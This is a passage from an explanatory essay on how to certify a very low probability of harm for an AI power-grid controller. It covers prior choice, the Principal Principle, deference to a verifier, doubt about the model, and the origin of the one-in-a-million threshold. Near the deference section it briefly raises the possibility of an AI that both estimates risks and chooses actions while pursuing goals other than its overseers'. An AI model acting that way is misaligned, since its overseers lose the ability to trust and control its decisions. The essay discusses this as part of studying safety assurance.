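and the reference prior maximises a limiting form of it as the repetitions increase. For a single blackout rate, this gives the Jeffreys prior.

Bernardo calls the result "objective" only in the sense that it depends on nothing but the assumed model and the data. He compares the prior to a jury chosen from people with no connection to the case, so that the testimony outweighs their earlier opinions. He also strongly discourages using flat priors uncritically, because they can hide assumptions that dominate the analysis.

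A model with several unknowns may need a different reference prior for each question. The verifier might use one prior to estimate how often relays stick and another to estimate how often blackouts occur. Both estimates could follow the rule and still not be the credences of any single reasoner, even an ideal one.

### No fatal blackouts in T years

Suppose a controller, or a fleet of independent copies, has run for a total of T years without a fatal blackout. The probability of this record at a constant rate λ is exp(−λT). If the prior is proportional to λ^(a−1), the posterior is proportional to

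λ^(a−1) × exp(−λT)

and its mean is a/T. A uniform prior has a = 1, the Jeffreys prior has a = 1/2, and a prior proportional to 1/λ has a = 0.

| Prior | Mean rate after T quiet years | After 40 quiet years | Quiet years needed for a mean of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/T | 1 in 40 | 1,000,000 |
| Jeffreys | 1/(2T) | 1 in 80 | 500,000 |
| 1/λ | none | none | none |

With the 1/λ prior, the total weight near λ = 0 is infinite, and it stays infinite however many years pass without a fatal blackout. The weights can't be rescaled to add up to 1, so there is no proper posterior. The prior that solved Bertrand's problem for rates gives no answer for a controller that has never caused a fatal blackout.

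An engineer could avoid this by excluding rates below some minimum. After forty years without harm, a minimum of 1 in a billion per year gives a mean rate of about 1 in 660, and a minimum of 1 in a billion billion gives about 1 in 1,500. Kass and Wasserman warn that when a prior of this kind causes problems, a very spread-out proper prior is likely to cause similar ones.

A mean of one in a million also leaves considerable doubt about whether the rate is below that figure. After 500,000 years without harm, the Jeffreys prior gives only a 68% probability that it is. Reaching 95% takes about 1.9 million years under the Jeffreys prior and three million under the uniform prior, and a frequentist would also require three million for 95% confidence.

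The form of the question matters even more than the choice between these priors. Jeffreys used different priors to test whether a quantity has one exact value. Suppose we give even odds to the hypothesis that the software is perfect and can never cause a fatal blackout, and otherwise spread the annual probability p uniformly from 0 to 1. After T quiet years, the weight on imperfect software is 1/(T + 2), and the average p for imperfect software is also 1/(T + 2). The annual probability is therefore

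1/(T + 2)²

which reaches one in a million after 998 years instead of a million. A developer who can choose whether to test for perfection or to estimate a rate can thus shorten the wait about a thousandfold.

### Priors in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear engineers have to estimate failure rates from very few failures. In *Constrained Noninformative Priors*, a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Atwood (1994) explains that choosing a prior by rule appeals to them because people with various agendas will challenge a risk assessment, and a prior that favours nobody is easy to defend. But such a prior can be unrealistic. For equipment that may fail when needed, the Jeffreys prior has a mean of one half, which means expecting the equipment to fail half the time before seeing any data.

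Atwood's example is a backup system that injects water into a reactor when the normal supply fails. The records covered seven years and six ways the system could fail or fail to recover. With all seven years pooled, the Jeffreys prior gave a probability of failure on demand of 0.058. The customer wanted to know whether this had changed from year to year, so the engineers repeated the calculation for each year. Every year's estimate was higher than the pooled one, because each year had so few cases that the prior pulled the estimates strongly towards one half.

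Atwood proposes a prior with a realistic mean that is otherwise as uninformative as possible. He chooses it by maximum entropy after rescaling the unknown quantity as the Jeffreys rule does. With this prior, the yearly estimates became comparable to the pooled one. The year 1993, when the system had only two unplanned demands, went from the worst result to one of the better ones. The priors' means came from the pooled records, which included 1993. Atwood notes that a prior whose mean comes from data should also reflect the uncertainty in that mean, but he sets this problem aside.

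For a rate with a prior mean of λ₀, the estimate after n events in t years is

(n + 1/2) / (t + 1/(2λ₀))

Suppose experience with similar controllers suggests a prior mean, λ₀, of 1 in 10,000 per year. Forty years without harm then lower the estimate by less than 1%. If the engineers instead set λ₀ at one in a million, the same record gives 0.9999 in a million, and the controller just passes. The record barely changes the estimate in either case, so the result depends on the person who chose λ₀.

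Equipment often has no recorded failures, and *Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio 2014) sets out the options for estimating its failure rate. Engineers can use a deliberately pessimistic estimate, such as one based on the Jeffreys prior, or add data from similar equipment. Atwood and Vaurio think data from similar equipment often gives more accurate results. But using it brings back the reference class problem, because someone has to decide which equipment is similar.

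### Short descriptions

None of these rules suits a world model that generates its own theories without limit, because an endless list can't have equal weights that add up to 1. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to favour short theories:

P(τ) ∝ 2^(−L(τ))

where L(τ) is the length of theory τ in bits. The Scientist AI design uses a prior of this kind, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* leaves open how to choose the language for the theories, and even whether Bayesian methods are neutral enough about which theories to consider.

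A theory's length depends on the language it is written in. Any general-purpose programming language can express the theories of any other by using a translator program, so the lengths differ by at most the length of the translator. That limit doesn't help much in practice, because a difference of 20 bits, less than three typed letters, changes a theory's weight about a millionfold.

Suppose one auditor's language has a short expression for "hidden fault shared by the relays", so that theories A and B are equally long. Another auditor's language has no such expression, and describing the fault in it makes B 20 bits longer than A. Before any data arrive, the first auditor's probability of a fatal blackout is 5% a year and the second's is about 1 in 10 million.

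Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), expects theories from the human literature to get more weight than completely new ones, because a known theory can be written briefly as a reference to a paper or an encyclopedia entry, while a new one has to be spelled out in full. He sees this as an advantage because the AI would be less likely to overlook known dangers. But a new controller may fail in ways that no one has written about, and the prior gives these the least weight.

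### When data settle the disagreement

Data can make the choice of prior matter less. In Bengio and colleagues' convergence result, the prior only sets the starting log odds between two theories, so enough independent data outweigh it. Kamary and Robert (2014), in *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors*, find that conclusions sometimes remain fairly stable across a large range of uninformative priors.

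But the two auditors' odds on B will always differ by a factor of a million, because Bayes' theorem multiplies both by the same number. Their disagreement stops mattering only when the data make B's weight negligible for both of them. How long this takes depends on what B's rivals predict about events that occur often.

The auditor with the longer description of B would pass the controller from the start. The other would start B's weight at one half and pass the controller only after 17 prompt relay responses or 110 quiet years had lowered that weight enough.

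Now suppose B is a rare-fault theory that agrees with A except on fatal blackouts, which it puts at 1 in 100,000 per year. If B is 20 bits longer than A, the controller passes immediately. If they are equally long, the figure starts at about 5 in a million, and the controller needs about 220,000 years without a fatal blackout to pass. More relay tests would not help, because both theories predict the same results. No one will run this grid for 220,000 years, so the choice of language decides whether the controller gets its certificate.

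Kass and Wasserman reach a similar conclusion about formal rules in general. They consider Jeffreys's rules and their variants reasonable for large samples, but think it dangerous to trust any default prior when the sample is small compared with the number of unknowns.

### Seidenfeld's objection

The American philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Why I Am Not an Objective Bayesian* (1979) that rules for representing ignorance conflict with Bayesian updating. The paper responds to a defence of objective Bayesianism by the philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz.

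The Jeffreys prior shows how this can happen, because it depends on the planned observations. Suppose an auditor plans to watch the grid for forty years, and a fatal blackout occurs on the last day. Her Jeffreys prior for the yearly rate λ is proportional to 1/√λ, and she estimates the rate at 1.5/40, or about 1 in 27. A colleague plans to watch until the first fatal blackout, so his Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/λ. From the same record, he estimates 1 in 40, though both began equally ignorant about the controller. In ordinary Bayesian updating, a plan for when to stop watching does not affect what a given record shows about the rate.

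### Priors by agreement

By the 1950s Jeffreys no longer claimed that logic singles out one prior. If several methods turned out equally good, he wrote, people could choose one "by international agreement", as they had with units of measurement. When the statistician Leonard Savage said that no one had defined "know nothing" precisely, Jeffreys questioned whether a definition was needed.

A conventional prior could make the certified figure impersonal, as a temperature in degrees Celsius is. But the regulator's limit would have to name the convention, since the same forty quiet years give 1 in 40 under one prior and 1 in 80 under another. The convention would also have to be in place before developers submit their figures. *A Catalog of Noninformative Priors* (Yang and Berger) lists priors derived by many methods for a wide variety of models, and a developer with a free choice among them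 could pick whichever makes the controller look safest.

Berger defended conventional priors in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (2006). Experts can usually state a few features of their opinions but not a complete distribution over many unknowns, so a well-studied formal prior is a reasonable default for the rest. He recommended trusting formal methods and being more cautious about casual ones, such as choosing a flat prior out of habit. The designers chose equal weights on A and B casually, even though the principle of indifference gives the same weights.

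The British statistician Michael Goldstein took the other side in the same journal that year. In *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, he argued that many important practical problems can be tackled only with subjective judgments, which he also saw as an essential part of scientific analysis.

The zero-incident calculation supports parts of both positions. With the Jeffreys prior and only forty years of data without an incident, no controller gets an estimate near one in a million per year, so the convention would at least protect the region from an unfounded certificate. A developer who wants to claim a lower figure has to bring in theories about relays, overloads and software. Someone then has to decide which theories to include and whether relay failures are independent, and a convention for choosing priors doesn't answer either question.

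## When a certified chance should set a person's own credence

If laboratories agreed on a prior, they would know which figure to compute, but a resident working out how worried to be about a fatal blackout would still have to decide whether to adopt the certified figure as her own credence. Lewis's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) proposes the best-known rule for adopting a probability as one's credence. But the rule applies to chances, and the certified figure may not be one.

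### The Principal Principle

Lewis begins with a coin that someone will toss at noon. If you are sure that the chance of heads is 50% and know nothing else relevant, your credence in heads should be 50%. Now suppose you also know that the coin's centre of mass is displaced and that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. If you are still sure that the chance is 50%, your credence should still be 50%, because these facts matter only as evidence about the chance. After the toss, a fairly reliable witness tells you that the coin fell heads. Your credence should now be close to 100%, although the chance just before noon was 50%.

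Lewis thought that the rule behind these answers captures all we know about chance, so he named it the *Principal Principle*. Let C be a reasonable initial credence function, meaning the credences that a reasonable person could start with before having any evidence. Let X be the proposition that the chance of event A, at time t, is x. For any evidence E that is compatible with X and admissible at t,

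C(A | X and E) = x

If you suppose that the chance of an event is x, and the rest of your evidence is admissible, your credence in the event should be x.

The principle concerns initial credences. According to *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017), Lewis would call someone with such credences a "superbaby". An engineer's present credences are her initial credences updated on everything she has learned since, so the principle also applies to her as long as all of that evidence is admissible.

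People are rarely sure how large a chance is. In Lewis's last question, you have a credence of 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Your credence in heads should be the weighted average, which is 62%. The verifier averages theories A and B in the same way. The result is the engineer's own credence only if the theories' harm probabilities are chances and the weights match her confidence in the theories.

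Someone who is sure that the chance of a fatal blackout is below one in a million should also have a credence below one in a million that it will happen, even if she has no idea how far below the chance lies. Her credence should be a weighted average of the chances she considers possible, and an average can't be larger than the largest number in it.

### Admissible evidence

Lewis did not define admissibility, but he described admissible evidence as information that affects your credence in an outcome only by affecting your credence about its chance. Schwarz, in *Can evidence be inadmissible?*, gives the simplest reason for such a restriction. If your evidence includes the fact that the event didn't happen, your credence in it must be zero, whatever its chance was.

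Two kinds of information are generally admissible at a time t. One is history up to t, including earlier tosses and every physical detail of the coin. The other is how the chance depends on history, such as the fact that a coin of a certain shape would be fair.

On 1 January, the admissible evidence about the grid includes the relay inspection records, the controller's code and every past blackout. An engineer who reads that some relays are faulty may revise her estimate of the chance of a fatal blackout this year. Once she has settled on a chance, the records should have no further effect on her credence. An August news report that the controller caused a fatal blackout in the region is inadmissible relative to the chance on 1 January. After reading it, she should be nearly certain that a fatal blackout happened, however small its chance was at the start of the year.

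Some information about chances is inadmissible too. In Lewis's example, you walk through a labyrinth, choosing each turn by coin toss, and at 11:00 your chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42%. If someone with foreknowledge told you at 11:00 that your chance at 11:30 would be 26%, you would learn that you were going to take some bad turns. If the chance of a fatal blackout during the rest of the year will jump on 1 July because of a heat wave, that fact is inadmissible on 1 January, but it is admissible that the chance would jump if a heat wave came.

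Lewis noted that the principle is empty if no evidence is admissible and inconsistent if all evidence is. Meacham pointed out in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* (2005) that philosophers still disagreed 25 years later about which evidence is admissible. The difficult cases matter little for the certificate, because nobody licensing a controller has information from the future.

### From the model's figure to the chance

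A larger difficulty is that the principle starts from a chance, and the certificate doesn't provide one. Dalrymple and colleagues define the verifier's proof as relative to the world model. The certified figure is the probability that the model assigns to harm, so it is evidence about the chance, and its strength depends on how good the model is. (If deterministic systems have no chances except 0 and 1, the figure can only be evidence about which of the two applies.)

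An engineer who has been relying on the figure could have reason to stop, for example if an auditor finds that the model treats relay failures as independent when all the relays came from one faulty batch. The figure then gives the engineer little reason to believe that the chance is low, even if the verifier's arithmetic was correct.

The grid may also move outside the conditions the model describes, for example because a summer is hotter than any in the model or the company connects a new power station. A certificate that was correct for the old grid could then be useless for the new one. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume such shifts will happen, because powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations.

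An incident report that the controller has already caused a fatal blackout this year settles the question directly. A report of a near miss, in which the controller overloaded a line but the operators stepped in, is evidence about the model. How much it should change her credence depends on how much she already doubted the model.

### How much doubt about the model adds

Suppose the engineer has a credence of 0.999 that the model is adequate, meaning accurate enough for this purpose. If it is adequate, the probability of harm this year is one in a million. If it is inadequate, she thinks the probability is 1 in 1,000. Her credence in harm is then

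0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000002

or two in a million. Half of it comes from the 1-in-1,000 doubt about the model.

The same calculation with other numbers gives:

| Certified figure | Doubt about the model | Harm if the model is inadequate | Credence in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.0 in a million |
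| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 101 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 in a million |

In the last row, the developer has made the certified figure a thousand times smaller, but the engineer's credence is still half its value in the second row. Any further improvement inside the model would barely change her credence.

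A near miss can quickly raise the engineer's doubt about the model. Suppose the probability of a near miss is 1 in 1,000 per year under the model, and she would put it at 1 in 10 if the model were inadequate. One near miss multiplies the odds against the model by 100 and raises her doubt from 0.1% to about 9%. Her credence in a fatal blackout over the following year is then about 92 in a million.

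### Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general form of this calculation. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument in a risk report is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose it puts that probability at one in a billion. If a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the reader's probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. Bishop and colleagues' worst case for software uses the same calculation, with the probability of failure set to 1 whenever the expert is wrong.

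A doubt of 1 in 1,000 may be generous to the report. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that top journals do. Retractions also miss many errors. The paper sorts errors into three kinds, and the probability that the argument is sound becomes

P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

where T means that the background theory is adequate, M that the model built from it is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about heat from radioactive decay. A model failed in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. The designers left out a reaction of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. As for calculations, programmers took nine years to find a bug in a search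 routine in Java's standard libraries, which appeared only with very large lists.

For the grid, T might be the physics of power flow, M the description of this region's relays and customers, and C the verifier's computation. If an engineer assigns them probabilities of 0.9999, 0.995 and 0.999, her doubt is about 0.6% and her credence in harm is about 7 in a million. Nearly all the doubt comes from M and C. A proof that outsiders can check, as Dalrymple and colleagues want, would raise her confidence in C but not in M.

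Adding more theories to the world model helps only partly. Ord and colleagues note that an argument can allow for errors in its parts but cannot fully allow for the possibility that the argument itself is flawed. Allowing for that requires a further argument from outside.

### Where the formula is weak

Ord and colleagues test the formula on particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven put the risk from a hypothetical form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far above the estimated risk. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the earlier work. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody could have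 observed the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year.

The probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate. Even if the chance of a flaw in the Large Hadron Collider's safety argument were only 1 in 10,000, that probability would have to be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths below 1,000. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea of its value. The engineer is somewhat better off, because blackouts on grids with human operators give her a rough idea of what happens when something unexpected goes wrong. But she would still be guessing if the controller could fail in new ways.

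Ord and colleagues argue that when an unreliable model gives an extremely low estimate of risk, the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because almost any other value is higher. Possible overstatement also affects credence much less than possible understatement. If an inadequate model meant no risk at all, a doubt of 1 in 1,000 would lower the engineer's credence only from 1 to 0.999 in a million.

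A second, independent argument can reduce doubt about the first. This answers another objection, that doubt never disappears and so no risk could ever be acceptable. Suppose another laboratory builds its own world model, also gets one in a million, and has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being inadequate. If the errors are independent, the probability that both models are inadequate is one in a million, and the engineer's credence falls to just over one in a million. If the laboratories share relay data, so that the second model is inadequate in half the cases in which the first is, her credence is about 1.5 in a million.

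In legal scholarship, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to the Large Hadron Collider. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano had mentioned in a talk a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. If that estimate is right, the risk is small enough to ignore, so a court is left to ask how likely the estimate is to be flawed. The grid's regulator could ask the same about her certificate.

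### Undermining and the New Principle

The Principal Principle faces a problem, now called *undermining*, if the chances depend on everything that ever happens. Lewis wanted to believe that they do, so that two worlds with the same particular events would have the same chances, but he had already seen the problem in 1980.

Imagine a world that consists of four coin tosses, where the chance of heads is just the share of tosses that land heads. If two land heads, the chance of heads is 1/2, and the chance of four heads in a row is 1/16. The Principal Principle then requires a person who supposes that the chance of heads is 1/2 to have a credence of 1/16 in four heads. But four heads would make the chance of heads 1, which contradicts the supposition, so the credence must also be zero.

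In 1994 Ned Hall, Michael Thau and Lewis himself published a revised rule, the *New Principle*. Let T be the complete theory of chance for the world, H its history so far, and ch the chances at the present time. Then

C(A | H and T) = ch(A | T)

The new rule replaces the chance of A in the old rule with the chance of A given that T is true. In the four-toss world, T holds only if exactly two tosses land heads, which leaves six of the 16 possible sequences. A run of four heads gets a credence of zero, as it should, and the sequence heads, heads, tails, tails gets 1/6 instead of 1/16. The credence that any single toss lands heads remains 1/2, because half of the six sequences have heads on that toss.

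In *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael rejects one of the problem's assumptions, that someone who uses chances as a guide has to suppose the whole theory of chance is true. The problem also doesn't arise for propensity theorists who think that a chance doesn't depend on how events turn out.

The dispute makes little difference in the grid example. One year on one grid is a tiny part of the world's history, so the chance of a fatal blackout that year is almost the same with or without the supposition T. An engineer's doubts about the model are likely to change her credence far more than supposing T would.

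### Chance as an expert

We can also understand the principle by treating chance as an expert. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1988 that an expert is any source of probabilities whose values you would adopt on learning them. A good weather forecaster may count as an expert about rain, and chance would be an expert about every event that has a chance.

Hall later distinguished experts who have more information than you from experts who are better at judging what information implies. He put chance in the second group. If you know something that such an expert doesn't, you adopt the expert's probability conditional on what you know. Someone who has learned that the coin landed heads would therefore use the chance of heads given heads, which is 1. On this approach you no longer have to decide whether the evidence is admissible, because the probability you adopt is already conditional on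 it.

An engineer could treat the verifier in the same way. If the manufacturer warns her about a batch of relays, she can enter the warning and compute a new figure. This works only if the model has a variable the warning applies to. If no theory in the model includes relay batches, she has to judge the warning's effect herself.

### Deferring to a source that may be wrong

A human expert or a verifier can be unsure of its own reliability. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, describe a source as *modest* if it is less than certain that its own probabilities are the ones to adopt. The usual rule, *Reflection*, requires you to match the source exactly:

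your credences, given that the source's are ρ = ρ

Matching your credence to a source's probability fails when the source is modest. Suppose the relays are either sound or faulty, and your credence in each is one half. If they are sound, the source gives "sound" a probability of 90%. If they are faulty, it gives "faulty" a probability of 80%. When you hear "90% sound", you know that the relays are sound, because otherwise the source would have given "sound" 20%. Your credence should therefore be 100%, not 90%, even though the source is clearly useful.

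A repaired rule, *New Reflection*, matches the New Principle. It has you adopt the probabilities that the source would have if it learned its own probabilities. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too weak. Suppose a source gives "faulty" a probability of 80% when the relays are sound, and "sound" a probability of 80% when they are faulty. If it learned its own probabilities, it would work out the truth, as you would if you learned them, so New Reflection allows you to defer to it. Yet if you let it place a £1 bet for you at even odds on whether the relays are sound, it would lose every time.

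Dorst and colleagues propose that you defer to a source when, for every decision, you would rather use its probabilities than your own. They call this condition *Value* and compare it to giving someone power of attorney. They prove that it is equivalent to *Total Trust*, which requires that if you learn only that the source's estimate of a quantity is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t. This must hold for every quantity and every threshold t, and also with "at most" in place of "at least".

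The "at most" version fits a safety certificate closely. A regulator who totally trusts the verifier and learns only that its figure is at most one in a million should have a credence of at most one in a million. If doubt about the model leaves her credence at two in a million, she doesn't totally trust the verifier, and there must be some decision she would rather make herself. Suppose the controller saves £15,000 a year and a fatal blackout would cost £10 billion. The expected annual loss is £10,000 at one in a million, so the controller is worth having, but £20,000 at two in a million, so she would refuse it.

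She can still defer to the verifier on some questions. Dorst and colleagues point out that you may defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. *Local Trust*, a later post in a series based on the paper, develops this case. In one example, Alice is overconfident when she gives an event a 75% chance. You wouldn't adopt her 75%, but you would still do at least as well by letting her decide as by deciding yourself without knowing her probabilities.

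The regulator could let the verifier decide how much spare generation to schedule for tomorrow, and still decide for herself whether the controller should have a licence. Dorst and colleagues also prove that deferring in their sense means expecting the source's estimates to be more accurate than your own, on any reasonable measure of accuracy. She can check this against daily records for demand forecasts, but for fatal blackouts she has to rely almost entirely on her opinion of the model.

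These results assume that the source's probabilities serve your goals. An AI system that both estimates a risk and chooses the action may pursue other goals, and then accurate probabilities alone are not a reason to let it decide for you. One attraction of Bengio's goal-free predictor is that a human decision-maker can use its output without taking its advice.

### Attempts to justify the principle

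Lewis offered his answers about the coin as evidence for the Principal Principle, hoping readers would find them obviously right. He did not derive the principle from anything more basic, but the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has since tried to derive it from the aim of having accurate credences.

His argument measures inaccuracy with the Brier score, counted as a penalty instead of a payment. If the event's chance is x, the average penalty for a credence of c, weighted by chance, is

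(c − x)² + x(1 − x)

which is lowest when c equals x. Suppose the regulator has a credence of 1 in 5 in a fatal blackout, although she is sure that either A or B is true and neither puts the chance above 1 in 10. If B is true, changing her credence to 1 in 10 lowers the expected penalty from 0.10 to 0.09. If A is true, it falls from about 0.04 to 0.01. A credence of 1 in 10 is therefore better by the standards of both theories. Pettigrew applies this reasoning to whole sets of credences, including conditional ones. If yours violate the principle, there are others that every possible chance function expects to be more accurate.

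The argument's weak point is that it uses chances to calculate the expected penalty. Someone who doubts that chances should guide her beliefs can also doubt that they should determine which beliefs count as accurate. On any single occasion, a credence that differs from the chance may turn out closer to the truth.

The argument from the long run has a similar problem. Someone who always bets according to the chances will very probably do well over many bets. But "very probably" means that doing well has a high chance, and we need the Principal Principle to turn that high chance into confidence. In *Objective Probability as a Guide to the World* (1999), the philosopher Michael Strevens argues that every attempt to justify such a principle meets the same difficulties as attempts to justify induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past, and concludes that no justification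 can be found. That gives the regulator no particular reason to distrust the certificate, because she would need induction to trust any other evidence about the grid.

In his 2007 paper on the reference class problem, Hájek argues that the accounts of probability which seem to escape that problem are "no-theory theories", because they leave it obscure why probability should be a guide to life. If someone calls one in a million the grid's single-case propensity and says nothing more about propensities, a resident may ask why her confidence in a blackout should match that number. A frequency gives her a clearer reason, because a person who expects blackouts about as often as they occur will seldom be badly surprised, but she then has to choose which grids to count when calculating it.

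## Where the one-in-a-million threshold came from

Even a regulator who trusts the verifier needs a limit to compare its figure with, and someone has to choose that limit. The best-documented history of "one in a million" begins with cancer tests on mice, where the threshold was originally 1 in 100 million over a lifetime of exposure.

### A "virtually safe" dose

Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, traces of a cancer-causing herbicide turned up in American cranberries, and the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare advised people not to buy any that year. His department then asked the National Cancer Institute what amounts of such substances were safe. *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) reports that the institute's director asked the biostatistician Nathan Mantel how many laboratory animals it takes to establish that a substance is safe.

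Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, answered that no experiment can show a dose to be absolutely safe. If 100 mice receive a dose and none develops a tumour, the true risk P could still be as high as the solution of

(1 − P)¹⁰⁰ = 0.01

which is 4.5%. At any higher risk, a result with no tumours would have a probability below 1%. To show directly, with the same 99% assurance, that a risk is below 1 in 100 million would take about 460 million mice without a tumour. Mantel and Bryan thought huge studies might also defeat themselves, because some of the animals would almost certainly develop unusual illnesses and the researchers would have to admit that the drug might be the cause. Insisting on absolute safety could be dangerous too, since people would then accept a clean result in 100 mice as proof of it.

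They concluded that someone must first decide how small a risk counts as "virtual safety". As an example, they assumed 1 in 100 million, and added that other arbitrary definitions could be used as conditions required. When someone later asked Mantel how he had chosen the number, he replied, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

The next step is to get from the tested dose down to a dose with that tiny risk. Mantel and Bryan expressed each risk as a position on the bell curve. A risk of 4.5% lies 1.695 standard deviations below the middle, and 1 in 100 million lies 5.612 below. They assumed that each tenfold cut in the dose moves the risk down by at least one standard deviation. In the data they knew, the usual movement was about three for antibiotics and ten or more for many poisons, so one seemed cautious. The dose therefore has to fall by a factor of

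10^(5.612 − 1.695) ≈ 8,300

The more mice a manufacturer tests without finding a tumour, the larger the dose that counts as safe:

| Mice tested, none with a tumour | Highest risk at the tested dose | "Safe" dose as a share of the tested dose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 1/190,000 |
| 100 | 4.5% | 1/8,300 |
| 1,000 | 0.45% | 1/1,000 |

The 1 in 100 million is an upper limit on a frequency, the share of mice that would develop tumours at the "safe" dose. Mice of one inbred strain, kept in the same conditions, are a fairly definite reference class. But the 99% assurance applies only to the tested dose. Mantel and Bryan acknowledged that nobody can check the assumed slope at much lower doses, and they left it to judgment how to extrapolate from mice to people.

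### The drug-residue rule

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed such a number because of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a cancer-causing drug that made cattle grow faster. The law let farmers use a drug of this kind only if no residue remained in the meat. As the FDA later acknowledged, it could never conclude that no trace of a substance remained, so it had to decide how small a residue would count as none.

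In the Federal Register (1973), the agency proposed using the Mantel–Bryan method, except that it would estimate the slope from the animal data, using the lower end of a confidence interval, instead of assuming a slope of one. It described the resulting exposure as "arbitrary but conservative" and gave 1 in 100 million as an example of the risk.

The proposal also turned a frequency in mice into a probability for one consumer. If farmers gave a drug to at most 10% of the animals they sold, the FDA put a consumer's probability of eating the residue every day at 0.10, which reduced a risk of 1 in 10 million from daily exposure to 1 in 100 million. In practice, someone who ate beef daily would get the residue on about one day in ten. The FDA's version is more cautious on a Mantel–Bryan curve, where a tenth of the dose carries much less than a tenth of the risk.

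The final rule of February 1977 changed the limit to one in a million. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979* (2026), a set of notes with extracts from the notices, includes the explanation the FDA gave two years later. Many comments had called 1 in 100 million unnecessarily conservative, and the Commissioner agreed that it restricted useful products without much benefit to public health. The FDA reasoned that the permitted risk should be as high as possible without significantly increasing human cancer, so that farmers could go on using the drugs as Congress intended. Suggestions from outside the agency ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The FDA found it difficult to choose between 1 in 10,000 and one in a million, and chose one in a million because it was more cautious.

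To show how small one in a million was, the FDA's 1977 notice mentioned that the average American's risk of dying in a motor accident was about 1 in 4,000 per year. The comparison understated the difference, because the drug limit was for a lifetime. The yearly motor risk is 250 times one in a million, but over 70 years it adds up to about 1 in 57, or about 17,500 times the drug limit.

### A looser number with a stricter model

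Rodricks, then an FDA scientist, recalls these discussions in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (2019). He credits the number to Peter Barton Hutt, the agency's chief lawyer, who proposed a lifetime risk of less than one in a million. Hutt also proposed replacing the Mantel–Bryan curve with a straight line down to zero, so that half the dose carries half the risk.

Crump (2018), in *Cancer Risk Assessment and the Biostatistical Revolution of the 1970s*, explains why scientists had come to prefer a limit like one in a million. Until about 1960 toxicologists mostly assumed that every poison is harmless below some dose, so they divided the highest harmless dose by a safety factor. In the 1970s they realised that cancer could start from a mutation in a single cell. Substances that cause such mutations probably had no harmless dose, and the risk could rise in proportion to exposure.

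If the risk really is proportional to the dose, the Mantel–Bryan method is not cautious at all. Take the example of 100 mice without a tumour. At 1/8,300 of the tested dose, the straight line puts the upper limit on the risk at about 5 in a million, which is some 540 times the 1 in 100 million that Mantel and Bryan aimed for. The permitted dose under each combination of method and limit is:

| Method | Limit of 1 in 100 million | Limit of one in a million |
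|---|---|---|
| Mantel–Bryan, slope of one | 1/8,300 of the tested dose | 1/1,100 |
| Straight line to zero | 1/4,500,000 | 1/45,000 |

A regulator who moved from the top left of this table to the bottom right would have loosened the risk limit a hundredfold but cut the permitted dose by a factor of more than five. How strict a limit is therefore depends on the model used with it. For the grid controller, a certificate at one in a million from a world model that leaves out shared relay faults may allow more blackouts than one at 1 in 10,000 from a model that includes them.

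The change came in stages. *An improved Mantel-Bryan procedure for 'safety' testing of carcinogens* updated the method in 1975, before the FDA changed its limit, and used 1 in 100 million in its worked example. The extracts from the 1977 rule still refer to a Mantel–Bryan calculation, but at one in a million. Crump thought that no regulatory agency ever used the original method, according to *The origin of the 10⁻⁶ "one in a million" acceptable cancer risk* (2026), which reproduces parts of both histories.

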